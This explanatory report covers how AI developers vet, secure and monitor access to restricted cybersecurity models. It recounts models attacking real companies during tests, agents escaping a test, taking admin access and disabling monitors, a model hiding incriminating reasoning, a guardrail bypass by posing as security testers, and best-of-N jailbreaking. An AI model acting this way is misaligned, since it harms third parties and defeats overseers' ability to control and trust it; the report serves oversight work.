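Anthropic also asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. In OpenAI's equivalent, Know Your Business, Persona emails the contact named on the organisation's form. This shows that the company exists and that someone answered on its behalf. But an impostor can copy registration details, which are often public, and a criminal can register his own company. Even an applicant who does work for the organisation can leave a week after the check.

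Applicants submit a statement of use describing their work and what they want the model for. Under Anthropic's earlier rules, the applicant in AppSec Santa had to fill in a web form, describe some defensive work and promise to avoid a list of prohibited uses, and was admitted the same day. A reviewer can judge whether a description is plausible, but a false one is easy to write. The security company RSA cites an Anthropic finding that a state-sponsored group got round Claude's guardrails by "pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organizations". The group went after about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. These attackers lied to the model, and a human reviewer might have asked them for proof, but an applicant could tell the same lie on a form. The statement is more useful after admission, because the developer can compare it with what the user asks the model to do.

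The applicant then accepts legal terms. OpenAI's approved users must agree to a policy against cyber abuse, which forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. Anthropic has organisations attest that they have certain security controls. An attestation proves that somebody accepted responsibility, and it makes a lie a breach of the terms, so access is easier to end. But an organisation could still attest to background checks that it never ran. Anthropic can check some promises itself. In Claude Console, its developer site, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

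A provider has to judge whether an applicant's evidence is good enough, and it can mistakenly reject eligible applicants or approve ineligible ones. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Mistaken approvals are harder to count because an impostor who gains access has no reason to report the error.

On most products, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns the access on. At OpenAI, reduced refusals stay off by default even then. As a first test, OpenAI suggests asking the model to write a demonstration exploit for a well-documented flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, and running it only on a local machine. If the model complies, the settings are probably right, though the administrator may still have turned the access on for the wrong people.

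### How far the comparison with banks holds

OpenAI's vetting of individuals includes a government ID and a "know-your-customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The term comes from banking. A bank has to establish who a new customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. It asks what the account is for, compares later transactions with the answer, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. Banks, like AI companies, can't know what a customer intends, so they make anonymous use difficult and ensure that investigators have a name to follow.

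The two AI companies have copied the first part of this process quite closely, but the rest works less well for a model. Banks know roughly what a café earns, so one that suddenly deposits £2 million a week stands out. An approved penetration tester is supposed to make requests that look like an attacker's, so misuse is much harder to distinguish from her normal behaviour.

Money is also easier to trace and stop than information. A criminal who moves money usually has to send it through other banks, which have the same legal duties, and a court can freeze it along the way. Someone who obtains an exploit can copy it to a memory stick without involving another institution. It is hard to move large sums after being refused by every bank, but someone rejected by both OpenAI and Anthropic can still download an open-weight model without an identity check.

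Money launderers recruit "mules", people with clean records who lend out their bank accounts. A mule passes the document check because her documents are real. People can evade checks on access to AI models in the same way, by using an approved user's account.

### Administrators choose the people

Developers approve an organisation rather than vetting each employee, and the organisation's administrators choose who gets access. In Claude Console, Anthropic issues the permission to the organisation, and an administrator assigns it to workspaces. Administrators can add colleagues later without a new application. For the Red Team tier, they can add only members of the team named in the application, up to the limit of 75. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody.

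This arrangement is sensible because an employer knows much more about its staff than Anthropic does. The head of security at a bank knows who is on her team and who resigned on Friday. But Anthropic has verified only the company and the person who applied for it, and it relies on the employer to be careful about everyone else. A careless employer can widen access a long way without breaking any rule. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is eligible only for the lowest tier, the access applies to every user and nobody can narrow it, so a 40-person firm gives its receptionist the same reduced blocks as its malware analyst.

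OpenAI's settings for particular employees and projects are more selective, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on the default project, where unrelated work tends to collect. Previously, in June 2026, OpenAI told customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work. With named projects, a company doesn't have to run a second organisation, but one wrong setting can now make the model refuse fewer requests in a project that serves the public.

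### Keeping the account with its owner

Vetting applicants does little good if a thief can log in as an approved user. In August OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak users would need physical security keys from 1 September 2026, and it later gave existing users until 1 October.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When the user registers it with a website, the device generates two linked cryptographic keys, one public and one secret. The website stores the public key, and the secret key never leaves the device. At each login the website sends a fresh random message, and the device signs it with the secret key, but only for the web address where the user registered. A fake login page at a different address gets nothing a thief could reuse. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, says "no phishing email can steal" the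 key.

OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey, the software version of a hardware key, if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the user might be able to copy it to another device. The key must also identify its certified model to OpenAI when the user registers it. If she loses it, she can use another registered key or a recovery code, but recovery takes at least 48 hours and support staff cannot bypass it. If she loses all of these, she may lose the account permanently. That is harsh, but it prevents the old trick of calling the help desk and pretending to be a customer who has lost her key. A user who turns the protection off loses access to Daybreak and must verify her identity again to regain it.

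Physical keys don't stop a user from lending her account. They also protect the login more than the session that follows, so a thief who copies the cookies from a logged-in browser may not need the key.

Organisations face different requirements, which rise with the tier. The table gives the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Access | Login | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Physical security key and a second secure method | An eligible paid plan |
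| Daybreak Red | Enforced single sign-on | Approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API, by default |
| Anthropic Defense Access, organisations | Multi-factor login, resistant to phishing from 15 December | API keys that last no more than seven days, and none from 15 December |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login | Company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks |
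| Anthropic Specialized Access | The same, plus single sign-on | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |

With single sign-on, employees reach every service through their employer's login system. When somebody leaves, the employer closes one account, which also ends that person's access to Daybreak. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Some kinds, such as a code sent by text message, fail if the user types the code into a fake login page, so Anthropic is moving to kinds that resist phishing.

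API keys are another weakness. An API key is a string of characters that a company's software sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can make requests as that company. Programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code by accident. Anthropic's seven-day limit shortens the time a stolen key works. Anthropic also recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity to a system the customer already trusts and receives a short-lived credential. With OpenAI's list of approved network addresses, a thief can use a stolen key for GPT-6 Cyber only by sending requests through the customer's network.

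### Limits on sharing and resale

An approved company could get around the vetting by passing other people's requests through its account. The developer would see one trusted customer, even if a thousand unchecked people were using the account. OpenAI therefore forbids Daybreak users to resell their access, relay outsiders' requests, or build the access into anything that customers use. Anthropic treats serving customers without its explicit approval as grounds for removal. A bank that hires outside testers shouldn't lend them seats, because the testing firm has to apply for itself.

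A total ban would shut out the security industry, which protects other people's systems, so both companies make exceptions. OpenAI's partner programme, which began in June, lets selected security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic's exception at first covered only services run by the approved firm's own staff. By December it was also accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, provided Anthropic can retain the data. Staff at a vendor with an approved product could still misuse the vendor's own powerful access.

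### How many people a check stops

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a tier and 1 per cent of them are malicious. The check stops 80 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the honest ones. These figures are illustrative.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Rejected | 80 | 495 | 575 |

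The check reduces the share of malicious users from 1 in 100 among applicants to about 1 in 471 among those admitted. But, as with classifiers, most of the mistakes affect honest people, who make up 86 per cent of those rejected.

Suppose the developer also asks for a second document, and this raises the share of honest applicants it rejects from 5 to 10 per cent. It would reject 990 honest people, 495 more than before. Only 20 malicious applicants were still getting in, so even if the second document stopped all of them, the developer would reject about 25 more honest people for each attacker it stopped. That might be worth it for a tier that helps with dangerous viruses, but it isn't for a tier that helps analyse malware, where each rejected defender may leave flaws unfixed.

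Anthropic allows retries and OpenAI's system sometimes offers them, which also changes the result. If attempts were independent, three tries each would leave only about 1 honest person rejected but let in 49 of the 100 malicious applicants. Real attempts aren't independent, because an honest applicant without a passport will fail every time, while an impostor can bring a better forgery. Retries therefore probably help honest people less than they would if attempts were independent, and may help attackers more.

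### False and stolen accounts

The largest public example of evasion concerns copying models rather than hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The three companies compete with Anthropic, and none had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had devised ways around its access restrictions.

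If Anthropic is right, a well-funded group can open thousands of false accounts. That is strong evidence against relying on ordinary sign-up and on blocking certain countries, but weaker evidence against checking a passport and a live face, since the group would then have needed thousands of cooperative people or convincing forgeries. A document check makes each account more expensive, so it hinders an attacker who needs many accounts more than a spy who wants help with a single exploit and can spend a lot on one account.

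There is less public evidence about stolen accounts. RSA reports continued AI-driven phishing for login details, but it sells identity security, and its report covers them in general, not accounts with restricted access. OpenAI expects the pressure to grow. In November it reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. It released GPT-6 Cyber with additional identity and account security requirements.

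### Exclusion and privacy

Document checks exclude some people who pose no special risk. Anthropic rejects expired documents, damaged documents and temporary paper IDs, so a researcher waiting for a new passport may be unable to use Claude until it arrives. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Individual Daybreak users also have to buy a security key, and some certified keys don't qualify.

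Software faults also exclude some users. OpenAI has confirmed that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, which supports part of the forum complaint about lost access. It apologised, but those users had to reapply under the current rules with no promise of approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another unverified forum post, a user reported that OpenAI's system had listed the account as eligible and that Persona had then confirmed the form was complete, but that OpenAI replied that it couldn't verify the user's identity "or your account is ineligible". The user couldn't tell which of these problems applied, and they have different remedies.

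OpenAI's support staff can't describe the checks behind a decision. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an impostor who learns which check caught him can fix that part and try again. But telling applicants whether the problem was the photograph, the payment plan or the country would reveal very little. Anthropic offers a help form to people who have used up their attempts, and its staff can look at the records Persona holds when reviewing an appeal.

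Checking a person's ID and selfie puts their privacy at greater risk than a password does, because people can't change their faces after a leak. Anthropic says that Persona stores the images, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, doesn't train models on them, and shares them with nobody else unless the law requires it. This reduces the number of copies, but it also means that one company holds documents for applicants to both developers. A list of people who write exploits for a living would greatly interest a foreign intelligence service. Contracts limit what Persona may do with the images, but they don't prevent theft.

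A better defence of the checks is that few people face them. When Anthropic introduced them, it said they would apply in a "small number of cases", and most users never need a restricted tier. Among those who do, the burden falls mainly on people who work alone, because an independent researcher has to show her own passport, while one employee at a bank can show hers on behalf of the whole team.

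## Staff, contractors, testers and AI agents with privileged access

Identity checks and security keys cover people who apply for access as customers, but many of the people who can do the most with a restricted model never apply. A developer's own engineers use it before any customer does, contractors handle it on the developer's behalf, and outside evaluators test it with the safeguards off. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, use whatever permissions their owners have. A list of approved customers omits all of these privileged users.

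### Employees

A customer in the highest tier can send requests to a model. Depending on her job, an employee may also be able to change its filters, start a training run or copy the weights. Her employer approves her access and monitors how she uses it.

OpenAI staff had warned for years that internal access was too broad, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The company kept much of its code in one shared store, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. The concern grew as AI agents improved, because an agent can search in minutes what would take an employee months to read. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared store does not contain model weights.

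In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a meeting room for executives. Court documents allege that he also used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' travel. If the allegations are true, he misused a tool that his job allowed him to use, and checking his identity at login would not have stopped him.

OpenAI now has some checks on internal use. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), staff could not use GPT-6 Astra until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests how reliably the model behaves as the company intends. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company also monitors all internal traffic on Codex. But this monitoring is mainly designed to detect agents that depart from their instructions, so it is probably less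 good at catching an employee who gives a bad instruction to an obedient agent.

### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

A few people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, and Reuters covered Bloomberg's report in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

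The group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to a California state security bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Project Glasswing was meant to confine the model to secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the group gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Presumably this person had permission to use a vendor's systems for Anthropic's work, but not to use Mythos Preview privately or share it with a forum. In arrangements like this, the developer often approves the vendor and leaves the vendor to approve its own staff, so the developer may never assess the individual.

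Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment, according to The Next Web. But the group had no need to go further, because it already had access to the model Anthropic was trying to restrict.

According to Bloomberg, the group had used Mythos regularly since the launch, though not for cybersecurity, and still had access when the story appeared. The group's restraint was lucky, because no control enforced it. It may also have helped the group go unnoticed, since a reviewer looking for hacking will probably pass over ordinary questions. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its offensive cybersecurity abilities, according to The Next Web, but the limits on access failed on the first day.

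### Outside evaluators

Developers ask outside evaluators to test models before release, often with the classifiers off so that the tests show what the underlying model can do. An evaluator may therefore get more from a model than any paying customer. The developer chooses the evaluator and agrees the terms, but the tests may run in the evaluator's own environment, where the developer has less control.

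Some evaluators now work inside OpenAI, which signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes headings on a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

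OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot was much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has a security reason to limit their access, since each extra account with an engineer's permissions adds risk. But this leaves OpenAI deciding what these researchers can see, even though their role is to check on the company.

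Other terms limit what evaluators can publish. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms protect OpenAI's secrets more than they prevent misuse of the model.

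### The evaluations that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests were capture-the-flag challenges in which the models had permission to attack fictional targets in a test environment run by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but its instructions set no limits on where they could search. The test machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

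The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. If so, the testers accidentally caused attacks that an ordinary subscriber could not have caused even by trying.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

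- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning showed in all four runs that it had eventually recognised the company's system as real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get into more of its systems. Early in the run, the model had considered that it might be on the real internet, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
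- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had records of all three incidents, the earliest from April, but did not find them until late July. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 past runs. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring, or a careful check of the network connections beforehand, would have helped.

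By Anthropic's account, the models used a connection that people had left open, although Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out" of the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised a real system. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best but rightly warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

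In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had also hacked an outside system during testing. It blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Representative Lieu's office. Both developers had approved an outside tester without making sure its environment could contain the model. Anthropic then temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes, according to the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

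### Vetting a person does not vet her agent

Suppose a penetration tester has passed every identity check and has a client's permission to test one web application. She gives the job to an AI agent and leaves it unattended. The agent works through her account, so its requests look like hers. The AI developer has her passport, her employer's name and her record of reporting flaws, but none of these help it predict what the agent will do two hours later if the obvious approach has failed.

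In its September assessment of Astra, OpenAI said that the model could cause severe harm if malicious people used it, or if it took unauthorised actions when no user intended harm. Unauthorised actions are a risk during internal development as well as after release. Vetting users reduces the risk of malicious use but does very little to prevent unauthorised actions. It may even increase the potential harm from them, because an approved tester's agent refuses fewer requests and can do more damage when it makes a mistake.

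An agent may also have more permissions than its task requires. The tester might have passwords for six clients' systems, while the agent needs access to only one. She approves the agent by starting it, but she may not know about other agents it starts. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board and later gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test that did not permit either action.

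With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that can stop an agent whose reasoning or actions look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task running through the API stops. User review works well when the user is honest and paying attention, but it is a weak check on someone who wants the agent to exceed its permission.

### OpenAI's scope test

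After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its assigned task. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been attempting during the incident, and added honeypots, which are planted targets that a model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56 per cent of early tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

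OpenAI later reported that its specialised security model GPT-6 Cyber left the out-of-scope service alone in 99.93 per cent of runs, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. These runs omitted the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 100 per cent when they were included. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives the failure rates as 0.07 and 5.51 per cent, so the newer model went out of bounds about one seventy-ninth as often. That is a large improvement if the test reflects real work.

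Even a low failure rate matters when a company runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each had a 0.07 per cent chance of leaving their scope, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9993^1000, or about 50 per cent. At the older model's rate, about 12 agents would give the same chance. OpenAI chose hard problems, so failures are probably rarer in everyday work. But agents that share a message board do not fail independently, because one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

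As a rough rule, a model with a perfect score over 3,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A model may also behave better in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Fouad Matin, who leads cyber preparedness at OpenAI, told reporters that this was still a concern. In the Anthropic incidents, models attacked real companies partly because they mistook the situation for an exercise. A test run entirely in simulation can't show how a model behaves when it makes that mistake.

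Finally, the test measures only whether a model exceeds the scope it was given, and assumes that the user had the right to set that scope. A dishonest user could list somebody else's server as her own, and a model that stayed within its scope would attack it.

### Limiting what any one person or agent can do

Least privilege helps against a dishonest employee, a stolen account and a mistaken agent. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reduced standing privileges, which stay active even when nobody is using them. It said it had also strengthened the barriers around riskier work, so that breaking into one system would not by itself give access to the internet. The penetration tester's agent could have its own account, with access to only one client's application, that expires that evening.

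Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clearer instructions take almost no effort to write and are worth having, but they work only if the model interprets and follows them correctly, whereas closing the network connection works even if it doesn't.

Some permissions, such as switching off a model's classifiers or connecting a test environment to the internet, are dangerous enough that no one should be able to grant them alone. If a second person must approve, a permission is wrongly granted only when both people make the same mistake or agree to break the rules. The second person needs time to review the request and the freedom to refuse it, or the approval becomes a formality. OpenAI's August post does not describe such a rule.

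For agents, OpenAI has an automated equivalent called auto-review, which can reject an agent's proposed actions. In OpenAI's test of what models do after a rejection, a model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a poor configuration to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. Some automation is unavoidable because people could not approve every command from thousands of agents. But a person can still decide when an agent gets a new kind of permission.

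A company should store logs on a separate system where the people and agents they record have no permission to edit or delete them. Monitoring systems need the same protection. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) describes incidents in which agents interfered with the safeguards meant to watch them.

Reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is not enough to monitor it either. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to. For sensitive work, OpenAI's monitoring system also compares the transcript with network logs and other records, according to Diario TI.

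### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI set a rule for the most serious alerts. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

However, an agent could keep working for an hour after OpenAI's monitors raise a concern, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes and the pause could take another 30. The monitors may also be late to check the agent's work. For internal Codex work, they check at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

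The system was faster in a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

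None of this helps where the monitors are switched off, as they were in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. By the end of October, the monitors covered every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Managers will be tempted to make exceptions at that cost, especially for work that looks harmless, as Anthropic's test environments did because everything inside them was supposed to be fictional.

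### Whether senior staff are subject to the rules

OpenAI's alert rule applies to kinds of work, whatever the employee's rank. Taken literally, monitoring all internal Codex traffic includes the chief executive's, and the August post doesn't exempt senior staff. But it also doesn't say who may overrule a pause or approve an exception. An executive may only have to ask for a safeguard to be switched off, whereas an engineer has to persuade someone more senior. Monitors that look for unauthorised actions are therefore of little use against someone with the power to approve almost any action.

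Letting a senior person override a control in an emergency makes sense, because waiting for a committee during an attack could make the damage worse. But senior staff should not have permanent exemptions, because their accounts are attractive to thieves and junior colleagues may hesitate to question what they do. It would be safer to require a second approval for each override from someone who does not report to the person requesting it, and to send the board a record of every override.

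OpenAI's leaders have a mixed record on internal security. According to Reuters' sources, staff concerns about broad access had reached executives and the board. One source said that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That month OpenAI also announced it had paused some training for two weeks, which shows its leaders would accept a serious delay once the danger was obvious.

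Outside evaluators could provide a check that does not depend on executives, since Apollo's agreement gives it access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. But Apollo is assigned to find out whether models are secretly working against their developer, not whether managers are following the company's access rules.

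## Monitoring what approved users do

A developer can't know from vetting a customer whether the customer, a thief with her password or her AI agent will later misuse the model, so it has to monitor what the account does. Monitoring means reading text that customers often consider confidential, and much of the argument in 2026 was over who should keep that text and who may look at it.

### What a monitor can see

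A monitor is usually an automated system that scans prompts and answers and flags apparent misuse. It can examine a single request, one long task, or related activity across many sessions and accounts.

A monitor that examines one request at a time can block a harmful answer before the user receives it. Because it doesn't need to store anything afterwards, it works under zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. A single request can contain a lot of context, because software that calls a model often sends the conversation so far with each new message. But the customer's software determines what each request includes, so an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal his purpose.

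Some problems show up only over a long task. An AI agent that deletes a folder of backups may be doing exactly what the user wanted, or it may be causing a disaster if she had asked for a spelling correction, so the monitor has to see the original instruction as well as the command. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Much of OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's agents looks at whole tasks in this way.

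Monitors can detect other misuse only by comparing sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). A monitor that retains earlier requests could detect the repetition and block the account after, say, 20 attempts, which is impossible if it checks each request in isolation.

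Anthropic's safeguards depend on this kind of memory. Because Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every universal jailbreak, it aims to make the rest slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

A stolen login is also hard to spot from one request. A thief using an insurance company's account might ask ordinary programming questions, but at three in the morning and about systems the company doesn't own. Larger operations can divide the work between agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions during an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Monitoring a single session would have captured only part of the evidence.

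A simple invented example shows how harmless the parts can look. Suppose three accounts use the same model in one week:

- On Monday, the first account asks for a list of the departments on the public website of Northfield Clinic.
- On Wednesday, the second asks for a friendlier version of a notice telling the clinic's staff about a password change.
- On Friday, the third asks how a hospital's login system recognises an unfamiliar device.

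A patient, an office assistant and a student could each have made one of these requests. If all three accounts share a payment card, it looks more likely that one person is planning to trick the clinic's staff out of their passwords. The monitor can detect this on Friday only if it still has some record of the Monday and Wednesday requests and can link the accounts. It could also be wrong, because a firm the clinic hired to test its staff with fake phishing emails might make the same three requests.

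OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. She described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

### Who keeps the text

A system can't detect a pattern over time unless it stores some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have tried three ways of storing what the monitor needs. To compare them, suppose a monitor wrongly flags sessions run by the clinic's testing firm, an honest customer.

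Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default required that prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, be kept for 30 days. It already kept data from consumer accounts, so the rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). These organisations can turn on retention for one workspace, use the new models there, and keep ZDR everywhere else.

If the testing firm buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic already holds the text when the monitor flags it. By default, no employee can read it. The flag allows one of a small group of approved reviewers to open the conversation, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. Anthropic normally deletes the text after 30 days but may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. The reviewer might find the clinic's permission among the prompts and close the case.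 If the reviewer gets it wrong, the retention policy gives the firm no way to appeal.

Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. It still keeps the text for 30 days, but business customers can store it in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's Jon Turow told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

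When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The testing firm's security staff collect the report, look up the sessions in their own storage, find the contract with the clinic and decide that nothing is wrong. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data. The firm doesn't have to persuade an Anthropic reviewer, which removes much of the need for an appeal. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't explain what happens if Anthropic acts on its own alert and the firm disagrees. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer must choose all three to get this much privacy.

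OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI says these systems discard the data after analysing it and keep only narrow signals about any abuse. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

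OpenAI then uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. If it restricts the testing firm by mistake, the firm can appeal by sharing the sessions or other evidence. This is a clearer route than Anthropic offers, but the firm has to give up some confidentiality to use it. A law firm might need a client's consent to do that.

| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
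|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | The customer | The customer |
| Which people can read it | Approved reviewers, through a controlled process | The customer's own staff | The customer's own staff |
| What reaches the developer | The text itself, if Anthropic holds it | An alert without the text | The alert's category and severity |
| How a customer appeals | The policy gives no route | The customer reviews its own alerts, but the announcement gives no route for disputes with Anthropic | By choosing to share evidence with OpenAI |
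| Position in early December 2026 | In force since June | Public beta since late November | Rollout began in September, for approved customers |

Because Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was late, Anthropic made a temporary exception that let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under zero data retention (ZDR) while they waited. The beta opened on 23 November with support for Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft Foundry was due to follow.

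The rollout date for Private Safety Processing comes from iXBT (2026), a Russian technology news site. OpenAI's documentation on data controls now lists the system as an option for customers, who must first set up their own storage. It also refers to the technical white paper OpenAI promised in August, including an appendix on an arrangement called Private Retention.

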